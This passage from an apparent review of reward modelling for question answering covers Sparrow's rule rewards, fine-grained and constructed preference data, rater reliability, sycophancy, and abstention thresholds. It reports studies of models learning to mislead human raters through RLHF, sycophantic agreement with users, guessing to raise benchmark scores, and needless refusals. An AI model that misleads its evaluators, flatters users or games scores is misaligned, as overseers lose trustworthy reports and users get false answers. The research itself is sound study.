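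Even so, adding the rule reward made Sparrow break fewer rules. When the team trained it only on preferences, raters preferred its replies much more often than the original model's, but it also broke more rules when people tried to make it do so. The violation rate was lowest when the team combined the rule reward with training on conversations designed to provoke violations, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting replies to the original model's. In the final evaluation, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of such conversations.

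Sparrow did less well on several rules, including those against medical advice, legal advice and stereotypes. The team collected less data for these, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. It also suspects that the two rewards conflicted. Many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rule task and may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke a rule. Sparrow also often found convincing web pages to support medical answers, so a well-supported reply about a medicine could receive a high preference score even though it broke the rule against medical advice.

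Sparrow scores conduct separately from preference, but it judges support for factual claims mostly as part of the preference score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, which separates criteria that matter more directly for question answering. It uses one reward for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, one for factual errors and one for missing information.

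The rewards also apply to different amounts of text. Irrelevance is scored for each part of a sentence, factual error for each sentence, and missing information for the whole answer. In the tides example, the penalty for the Bay of Fundy would apply to the sentence that mentions it. If the whole answer received only a single score, the training algorithm would need many examples to learn which part had lowered it. Only a score for the whole answer can penalise an omission, because an omission has no location in the text.

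### The price of separate rewards

Separate rewards require more labels. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues collected 14,576 conversations in which people tried to provoke rule violations, and about 27,500 ratings of individual rules. These were in addition to about 73,000 preference comparisons, nearly a third of which were reused from GopherCite.

Greater agreement between raters partly offset the drawbacks of asking narrower questions. The team compared its specific rules with a single general rule against harmful statements. When two people rated the same conversation, their agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general rule, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

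The specific labels also trained better classifiers. The team measured how often a classifier gave a higher risk score to a conversation that broke some rule than to one that broke none. A classifier trained on individual rules did this 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained only on whether a conversation broke any rule. Even with half the data, the classifier trained on individual rules reached 81%. These results concern harmful conversation, where a vague question leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Factual support is already a fairly narrow question, so splitting it further might help less.

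Developers also have to choose the weights. A simple combination for question answering would be:

reward = −*w*₁ × irrelevance − *w*₂ × factual error − *w*₃ × missing information

The weights set the same kind of trade-off that a single reward model learns from raters' choices, but developers can see the weights and change them without collecting new comparisons. If a model starts leaving out essential facts to avoid the penalty for errors, its developers can raise *w*₃ and train again. With a single reward model, they would have to change the raters' instructions, collect new ratings, and hope that the choices shifted by the right amount.

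The right weights also depend on the stakes, and Glaese and colleagues suggest that the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness should eventually be adjustable after training. Separate scores also let a system put accuracy first, by ruling out answers with probable errors before comparing how complete the rest are. This method is only as reliable as the error detector, and a strict cut-off will sometimes discard the best answer because the detector wrongly flagged it.

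### Building pairs that test one principle

Another approach keeps a single score but compares answers that differ in only one respect, so that the label can reflect only that difference. GopherCite's training data included 5,817 pairs of this kind, more than a sixth of the total. Menick and colleagues made them from FEVER, a set of factual claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. In some pairs, both answers made the same claim, but one had a genuine supporting quotation and the other had random sentences, and the team automatically marked the first as better. When the researchers rated 50 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

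Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, built nearly all their training data this way. They began with 905,000 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and used a language model, mostly ChatGPT, to write some of the answers. Each kind of pair applies a stated principle:

| Principle | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | has more votes from forum users | has fewer votes |
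| Relevance | answers the question | answers a related question |
| Use of evidence | the model wrote it with relevant pages | the model wrote it without any pages |
| Truthfulness | the model's original answer, with or without pages | an answer in which the model has planted believable errors |
| Relevant evidence | the model wrote it from relevant pages | the model wrote it from irrelevant pages |
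| Thoroughness | combines the two answers with the most votes | has fewer votes than either of them |

Constructed labels don't depend on raters noticing what is wrong with an answer, so an answer with a planted error is always labeled worse, even if most raters would have missed the error. The truthfulness pairs also settle one conflict in advance by ranking an answer written without any evidence above one that started from good evidence but now contains errors. Before training, the team checked each kind of pair with human raters and dropped any for which the raters chose the intended answer less than 70% of the time.

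Rosset and colleagues also used a different loss, which specifies how far ahead the better answer should be. If *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the scores of the better and worse answers, and λ is the required lead:

loss = max(0, λ − (*s*₊ − *s*₋))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least λ. For forum answers, λ was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes, so an answer with ten times as many votes had to lead by 1. This restores some of the information about strength of preference that WebGPT discarded. For pairs involving answers written by a model, λ was usually fixed at 0.25. The loss therefore required a smaller lead over an answer with planted errors than over a forum answer with half as many votes, for which λ was 0.30, though the actual lead could be larger.

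To test the preference models, the team mixed the answers to a question with answers to related questions and had each model rank them. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a suitable answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. On Stack Exchange, a small model trained only on votes scored 31.2. Adding the relevance pairs raised this to 64.3, and adding the pairs for all the other principles left it almost unchanged at 64.6. GPT-4, a much larger model and OpenAI's best at the time, scored 45.5. Training on the relevance pairs targets exactly what this test measures, so the result is little evidence of whether the other principles worked.

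Rosset and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted the choices of WebGPT's raters. The small model trained only on votes was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With all the principles it reached 58%, and the best larger version reached 61%. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right 57% of the time. A reward model from OpenAssistant reached 76.5%, but its training data included WebGPT comparisons. The principles evidently captured only a small part of what WebGPT's raters preferred, although that doesn't show which standard was better. Rosset and colleagues didn't use their models to train a system to answer questions, which would have been a more direct test.

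### Feedback on particular passages

Constructed pairs can test only the faults that researchers thought of in advance. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators pointed out the faults themselves. They read answers that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had written from a supplied document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, with 19 options for disliked passages. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version of the answer formed a pair with the next, and the later version counted as better.

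Suppose an annotator highlighted the claim about the Bay of Fundy as unsupported and a later sentence as too vague. The first rewrite would fix only the claim, and the second would fix the vague sentence. An ordinary comparison between two separate answers would mix these faults with many other differences.

The team obtained 1,303 pairs from 277 annotated answers. Annotating and comparing two answers took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than comparing them without annotation. Careful reading seems to take most of the time, which suggests that skipping the detailed judgments in most WebGPT comparisons may have saved less time than one would expect.

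The team then trained Llama on different kinds of pairs, without a separate reward model. It used direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, which adjust the answering model itself so that the better answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the team converted their choices to Elo scores:

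| Training data | Pairs | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each rewrite and the next, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Each rewrite and the next, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point gap between the last row and ordinary comparisons means people would prefer the better model's answers about 73% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, or about 51% to 81%. The reduced sample did nearly as well as the full set, so most of the advantage seems to come from the kind of pair rather than the number of pairs. Splitting the rewrites into single steps made no significant difference either. Pairing the original answer with the final rewrite, which combines several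 corrections, did almost as well.

The annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better but hardly at all about which passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might agree with each other's marks if they saw them. That argument is stronger for matters of taste than for factual support. If one annotator highlights an unsupported claim and another doesn't, the second has probably missed an error.

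A rewrite can also introduce a new mistake or fit badly with the rest of the answer, and the paper acknowledges that not every step is necessarily an improvement. In some runs, DPO on these nearly identical pairs made the model's output break down completely. The experiments used only a model with eight billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would help the much stronger models of 2026.

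Each pair shows that fixing a fault makes an answer better, but none shows how much one fault matters compared with another. The model therefore has no direct training on whether to prefer an answer with an unsupported claim or one with a missing fact. Developers who want support to take priority would have to add pairs of such answers and label the one with the missing fact as better.

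## What raters reward in practice

WebGPT's priority order describes what raters should reward, and several studies have since examined what they reward in practice. Researchers compared raters with one another, read the reasons they gave, and changed the tone of answers to see whether the verdicts changed. Raters penalise the errors they notice, but they miss many, and they miss more when an answer is worded confidently.

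### What 73% agreement means

Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one rater preferred an answer and the other called a tie, so the 73% agreement between WebGPT's raters could describe different groups. Out of 100 comparisons, 73 identical verdicts and 27 opposite ones give 73%, but so do 60 identical verdicts, 26 half agreements and 14 opposite ones. Raters in the first group contradict each other almost twice as often as those in the second.

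Raters who guessed would agree about half the time, so 73% agreement is a little under halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. This also limits how well a reward model can predict an individual rater. Leaving ties aside, a model that always picked the answer most raters preferred would match a given rater between 73% and 84% of the time. It would reach 84% if every comparison split raters 84 to 16, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73, but only 73% if raters were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest.

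### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

Menick and colleagues selected GopherCite's raters by giving 100 people 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. The candidates all lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. To qualify, they had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on whether answers were plausible and supported, and at least 85% of the time on which answer was better, not counting ties. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds of screening brought the pool to 113.

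With only 20 items, luck affects who passes. On the preference test alone, someone who agrees with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run has about a 41% chance of scoring the 17 or more needed to pass, while someone who agrees 90% of the time has a 13% chance of failing.

Screening raters by their agreement with researchers makes sense for judgments of support, because the instructions define support and a rater who accepts a quotation that leaves out half the answer has misapplied the definition. But there is no correct preference between two good answers. If the researchers like brief answers and a rater likes detailed ones, the rater can fail for having different taste. A reward model trained on the remaining raters then learns roughly what the researchers would have chosen, and "human preference" is too broad a term for that. A team could avoid this problem by screening raters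 only on support and plausibility and accepting the preferences of those who pass.

Some of the gap between GopherCite's scores on Natural Questions and ELI5 may come from differences in how raters were recruited and screened. Raters found 80% of its Natural Questions answers plausible and supported, compared with 67% for ELI5. The Natural Questions raters came from the same pool that had supplied the training data. For ELI5, the team recruited new people who only had to get three of four easy practice items right.

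Even without a strict agreement test, a pool of raters can have a narrow range of viewpoints. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers from a version of WebGPT to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The team lists the contractors' viewpoints among the possible causes, along with the model's original training text, the search results and the researchers themselves. This version had learned only from demonstrations, but the reward model didn't correct the assumption that the wedding was American either, since the answer it scored highest said that there is no standard *American* wedding.

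### Detailed and minimal instructions

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to its human demonstrators' 56% of the time under the detailed criteria, and to the top Reddit answers 69% of the time under minimal instructions, with ties counting as half in both cases. It would be easy to conclude that minimal instructions favoured WebGPT by 13 points. But the Reddit test also used new raters and removed the references, and the two tests differed in other ways too:

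- The opponents were different. Demonstrators had the same browser and worked to nearly the same criteria as the raters, while many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers.
- Removing the citations did not disguise WebGPT's style, so raters may have been able to tell which answer came from Reddit. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that raters were told not to open.
- People who post on ELI5 want original, simplified explanations. The team did not want to judge answers on that.

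To measure the effect of the two sets of instructions, the team would have had to give the same pairs of answers to similar raters under each set.

Even the minimal instructions restricted how raters could judge accuracy. An answer counted as accurate if it had been true at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to "Who is the current US president?" This avoided penalizing old Reddit posts for being out of date, but few people asking the question would have accepted all three answers.

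When Menick and colleagues ran their own comparison with Reddit answers, raters preferred GopherCite's only 43% of the time. The team kept only Reddit answers that cited a web page and had a moderate length, which are better than average, so the result doesn't mean that GopherCite is much worse than WebGPT. The team also noticed that raters often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content. One rater found it hard to say which answer was more credible when both gave much the same information in different words.

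*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides more direct evidence that the rating procedure affects raters' judgments. One group of raters checked each answer for a list of specific errors and then scored it from 1 to 5. Another group only gave a score. In almost every case, the scores from the group that checked for errors were more closely related to the errors. This is partly to be expected, since the same people supplied both the error marks and the scores. Still, WebGPT's raters might have given unsupported claims more weight if they had been required to mark every one.

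### Confident errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested which faults matter most to raters who receive no list of criteria. The 900 texts in the test were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four language models and by people. One group of raters marked ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored overall quality by their own standards. The researchers estimated that, of these errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but much less.

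A second experiment helps explain why. The team gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Raters, who could use Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The first three columns below show their results, excluding refusals.

| Style of the text | Texts raters marked as having a factual error | Texts researchers marked | Most that raters can have caught | Points an error would cost |
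|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 1.29 |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 0.43 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 0.18 |

Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The fourth column divides the raters' figure by the researchers' to give the largest share of errors the raters could have caught, since some of their marks may have been false alarms. The last column converts these rates into reward-model scores by assuming, as for the planted mistakes in the WikiHowQA experiment, that raters reject an answer when they catch its error and otherwise choose at random. Under that assumption, stating an error confidently instead of cautiously reduces the score penalty for it by about 86%.

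The researchers sampled only about 60 texts in each style, so the true error rates for cautious and assertive texts may be closer than they look. They also knew what they were testing and admit that their marks are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain. Complicated language had a weaker effect. Raters found about as many factual errors in texts written for experts as in texts written for children, while the researchers found fewer in the expert texts.

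Raters also let their general impression of a text affect their judgment of its facts. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that the model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also rated it as less factual, even though they had been told in the instructions that a statement's truth doesn't depend on the request.

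This makes it harder to interpret rating data in which correctness and helpfulness rise together. In Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters scored answers separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and correctness was more strongly correlated with helpfulness than the other three were. Raters may well have valued correct answers, but they may also have assumed that an answer they liked was correct, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

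Assertive texts also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so training on such scores could make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found some early evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts raters considered equally good. This evidence is weak because the models differed in many other ways. Cohere's Command model sounded less assertive at the same level of quality, so a model doesn't have to sound certain for raters to like it.

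*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model with human feedback affects people's ability to judge its outputs. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the outputs came from the model before and after training. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by about 18 for programming problems. Because training can push a model towards the mistakes that raters are likely to miss, a rater's error rate can change, and a developer can't rely on measuring it once.

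### What experts notice

If raters miss errors because they don't know the subject, experts should do better. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Each pair contained a popular human answer and either a GPT-3 answer or a less popular human one. The experts explained each choice in a paragraph.

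The team then analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 comments from WebGPT's raters. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations, and WebGPT's raters mentioned it in 20 of their comments. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the explanations and six of the comments. WebGPT's raters were much more likely than the experts to base their decision on an answer's conciseness or specific details, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject.

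In one pair of answers, an expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break clots down. A reader without medical training would have little reason to doubt that claim. In another pair, about why people go bald on top, the expert preferred the answer that gave two causes to the one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both had missed genetics, which neither answer would have prompted a non-expert to consider.

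The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The two groups judged different questions and different models, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left room to mention more factors. Comments were optional for WebGPT's raters, so the ones they wrote may not be typical.

Even so, the most common decisive reason for both groups was that an answer was easy to follow, although WebGPT's instructions ranked coherence only fourth. The raters may still have followed the order, because two answers may often tie on the first three criteria and differ clearly in readability. But if raters miss most unsupported claims, they will see far more ties than they should, and readability will decide many comparisons that support was meant to decide.

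The reasons raters give can also differ from what they reward. Many of WebGPT's raters said they valued conciseness, yet they chose the longer answer 57% of the time. Both can be true if raters dislike padding but like the extra information that longer answers usually contain. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive.

Experts did not agree with one another much more than WebGPT's raters did. Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, where 1 is perfect. WebGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, which is about 0.46 on that scale if they chose each answer equally often. The experts' disagreements were mostly about how much each quality should count, which knowing the subject doesn't settle. There were also few experts. The 90% preference for GPT-3's answers in law, for example, comes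 from one person judging ten pairs.

### Citations that look convincing

Showing raters the sources should make up for some of their lack of expertise, but citations can also influence raters just by being there. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users comparing answers from pairs of AI systems with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. This is not surprising, since counting citations is much faster than opening them. A model trained on such votes could therefore be rewarded for adding links that don't make its claims any better supported.

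An earlier audit suggests that raters may even favor answers with less accurate citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 people assess answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 questions per system. The raters scored how far they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative, and judged whether its citations supported its sentences. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Citation precision, the share of citations that supported the sentence they were attached to, averaged 74.5% and had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived usefulness.

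The correlation is so strong that it presumably compares the four systems' averages rather than individual answers, and four points are weak evidence that people find answers with worse citations more useful. Liu and colleagues also explain that some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made their citations accurate but often produced text that didn't fit the question. People may have rightly marked those answers down for irrelevance. The result mainly suggests that usefulness ratings can't replace a check of the citations.

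### Agreeing with the person who asked

Raters may also reward answers that agree with the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training helpful assistants. They described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a response when the other features stayed the same.

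Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, so the data did not reward flattery regardless of accuracy. But agreeing with the user could partly offset the disadvantage of being false.

The 23 features did not capture whether the user was right, so they could not separate flattery from agreement with a correct statement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used a grader that took the validity of the user's claim into account to score responses in the Anthropic data and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Preferred responses validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect differed between collections, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.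 The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses across four collections.

Preference data thus seems to encourage agreement in some settings, such as personal advice, where Cheng and colleagues found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic responses. The effect is probably weaker for the factual questions that WebGPT's raters judged, because the raters hadn't asked the questions themselves. When a stranger asks why the government faked the Moon landing, an answer that agrees with the stranger flatters the rater only if the rater also believes the landing was faked.

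### Do ratings express preferences at all?

All of these studies assume that raters have preferences, even if the wrong things influence them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers on subjects they had no opinion about, then changed those answers when asked again. They argue that many ratings of AI responses are like these answers, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings.

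In two collections where people scored texts from 0 to 100, the same person sometimes gave very different scores to nearly identical texts. In PRISM, a set of conversations with chatbots, researchers found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of them. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

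The team then examined 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the text was identical. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference, and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from what they happen to notice. For instance, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

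These examples don't show that most ratings are meaningless, because the 25 non-attitudes are a majority only of the 44 cases, which were selected for being inconsistent. Someone who can't decide what score a greeting deserves may have no trouble choosing between a correct answer and a wrong one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than expressing an abstract preference, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

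The team rejects the common reply that raters' inconsistency is random and averages out over thousands of ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The reversals also don't show that the remaining raters were right, and the team leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

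Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and depended on the wording and the type of content, which suggests that inattention was not the only cause. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these inconsistencies are in the data that companies use, or how much they affect trained models.

The argument applies less to judgments of factual support than to questions such as "Which answer is more useful overall?" Whether a passage supports a claim does not depend on the rater's values, so a rater who gives two different verdicts has probably made a mistake in one of them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater may be consistent, so repeating the questions would not reveal this difference. Written criteria reduce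 the problem if raters apply them.

### Making ratings more reliable

Experts can catch errors that require knowledge to spot, but they are slow. Xu and colleagues' experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. At that rate, a set of comparisons as large as WebGPT's would take 5,400 to 10,800 hours, while WebGPT's raters needed about 3,600. A developer would also need experts for every subject people ask about. It makes more sense to reserve them for questions where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical questions, and for checking samples of other raters' work.

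Giving raters more time probably helps too. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of texts for errors. This typically came to over £13 an hour, so raters were spending less than three minutes on each pair. Nobody can check many facts that quickly, even with Google. WebGPT's raters took ten minutes. But these studies also differ in their raters, texts and instructions, so they can't show how much improvement a developer should expect from extra time.

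Showing raters evidence has the best experimental support of these remedies, since the WikiHowQA raters caught more of the planted mistakes when they could see relevant passages. Raters can compare a claim with a passage placed next to it, whereas a row of links mostly signals that support exists. Xu and colleagues add that judging facts only against the supplied documents covers just part of an answer. The expert who noticed the missing genetic cause of baldness needed knowledge from elsewhere.

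Asking separate questions about support, relevance and completeness helps raters consider every criterion, but it doesn't fully separate the judgments if one person answers all the questions, as the misplaced texts in Hosking and colleagues' study showed. Giving each question to a different rater would prevent a bad impression of an answer's relevance from lowering its mark for accuracy. The rater who checks the facts could also see each claim on its own, without the confident prose around it.

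Having several people rate each answer is another common safeguard, but taking the majority vote can cause more errors to be missed. If each of three raters independently has a 35% chance of catching a mistake, there is a 28% chance that at least two will catch it and a 73% chance that at least one will. Majority votes suit questions of taste, where one dissenter shouldn't decide the result. For factual support, it would be better to have someone check the disputed claim against its source whenever a single rater objects. This would produce some false alarms, but checking one claim is much quicker than rating a whole answer.

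## When the better answer is "I don't know"

A model that lacks good evidence can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. "I don't know" makes no claims about the subject, so it contains nothing unsupported or irrelevant, but it leaves the question unanswered. Anyone who ranks support, relevance and helpfulness by priority therefore has to decide whether abstaining is better or worse than giving a faulty answer.

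Suppose a fourth answer, D, to the question about tides is "I don't know." Of the other three, A is the most complete but has one unsupported claim, B is brief and well supported, and C misses the core question.

| Way of combining the criteria | Where "I don't know" (D) ranks |
|---|---|
| Strict order, helpfulness first | last: A, B, C, D |
| Strict order, support first | above A: B, C, D, A |
| Weighted sum, with D scoring 0 | above A only if an unsupported claim costs more than 4.5 points |
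| Threshold: plausible and supported | unclear, because D has no claim to support |

In the second row, reading "support first" literally puts D above A, though hardly anyone who wanted to understand tides would choose D. A model trained on such a strict order would also learn to decline whenever there was any chance that raters would find one of its claims unsupported. InstructGPT's evaluation instructions would favour A, because it is much more helpful than D, its fault is slight and the stakes are low. For a question about a child's medicine, the same instructions would favour D.

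Raters get little guidance on how to judge "I don't know." LAION's guidelines rank a reply that admits ignorance above an incorrect one. WebGPT's criteria don't cover declined answers, though "I don't know" would presumably count as "bad" on the scale for single answers in the Reddit comparison. GopherCite's raters had no instructions on this and little need for any, because the system always gave an answer and a quotation.

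### Truthful and informative

TruthfulQA deals with the problem by scoring truthfulness and informativeness separately. An answer counts as informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score 100% for truth and 0% for information. On the rating form that Menick and colleagues used, the short definitions were "is not wrong" for truthfulness and "tries to answer" for informativeness.

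Nakano and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when given a standard introductory text known as the "helpful" prompt. WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time.

GPT-3 with the helpful prompt had no comment when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. This was worse than WebGPT's answer, which was that you might cut yourself and annoy people. GPT-3 also had no comment when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, but here abstaining was better, because WebGPT gave its false answer about the power of thought.

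WebGPT still scored higher on both measures. Even if every answer GPT-3 attempted with the helpful prompt had been right, at most 51% of its answers would have been both true and informative, compared with 54% of WebGPT's. But 21% of WebGPT's answers were true without being informative, which is a lot for a system that rarely declined to answer. Part of the reason is that the team cut answers to 50 tokens (word fragments) and then deleted any unfinished sentence. This left about 3% of answers empty and may have removed the informative part of others.

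GopherCite shows the opposite pattern. It tried to answer nearly everything, and only 22.4% of its answers were truthful, compared with 31.0% for Gopher, the model it was built on. Gopher's lead came almost entirely from answers that were true but uninformative. The two models were about equal in how often their answers were both truthful and informative, so a developer who looked only at truthfulness would have thought training had made the model worse.

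### Declining below a threshold

Menick and colleagues added abstention to GopherCite after training. The system replies "I don't know" if the reward model's score for its top-scoring candidate answer is below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the system's coverage, the share of questions it attempts. The team also tried the probability that the answering model gave to its own answer, but the reward model's score was a better way to identify poor answers.

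With about 70% of questions attempted, the share of attempted answers that raters found plausible and supported rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. These percentages leave out the questions that the system declined. For every 100 questions, the results are roughly:

| | Good answers | Poor answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
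| Natural Questions, 70% attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70% attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, the system withheld 17 good answers and 13 poor ones, so most of the refusals were needless. On ELI5, it withheld 11 good answers and 19 poor ones, which looks like a better trade-off. These counts are rough because the test sets had only 115 and 121 questions. The 90% figure is higher than the 83.5% that raters gave to human-written answers, but the human answers covered every question. People would presumably have scored higher too if they could have skipped the hardest third.

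The preference formula fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so it is a little surprising that one threshold works for every question. GopherCite's reward model was also trained to predict whether raters would judge an answer plausible and supported, which may have helped put scores for different questions on a common scale.

Developers can change the threshold without retraining the model. But the method doesn't reliably catch answers that are supported but false, such as the one about Red Bull. It also can only accept or reject a whole answer. Menick and colleagues point out that WebGPT can abstain to varying degrees, because it imitated human demonstrations that included some evasive answers.

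Reporting coverage together with the error rate at least shows the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports both and doesn't treat lower coverage as a failure in itself.

### When a guess is worth the risk

Whether an exchange like GopherCite's is worth making depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

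*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero, and answering beats abstaining, when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

| Penalty for an error (*k*) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% |
| 1 | above 50% |
| 3 | above 75% |
| 9 | above 90% |

The same reasoning applies to GopherCite's refusals. If "plausible and supported" counts as correct, the refusal threshold on Natural Questions gives up 17 points to avoid 13 penalties, so it improves the score only if *k* is more than about 1.3. On ELI5, it improves the score once *k* is above roughly 0.6. If a poor answer is as bad as a good one is valuable (*k* = 1), the system should use the threshold for explanations but not for names and dates.

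### How tests reward guessing

The first row of the table is the basis of an influential argument about why models make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Because wrong answers aren't penalized, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. If developers tune their models to do well on such tests, the models will learn to guess.

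For example, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining, which always scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score responses from 1 to 10, and on that scale "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

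OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, illustrates the effect with two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it is wrong almost three times as often. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. A model that said "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both, because even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, was right in only 46% of its attempts.

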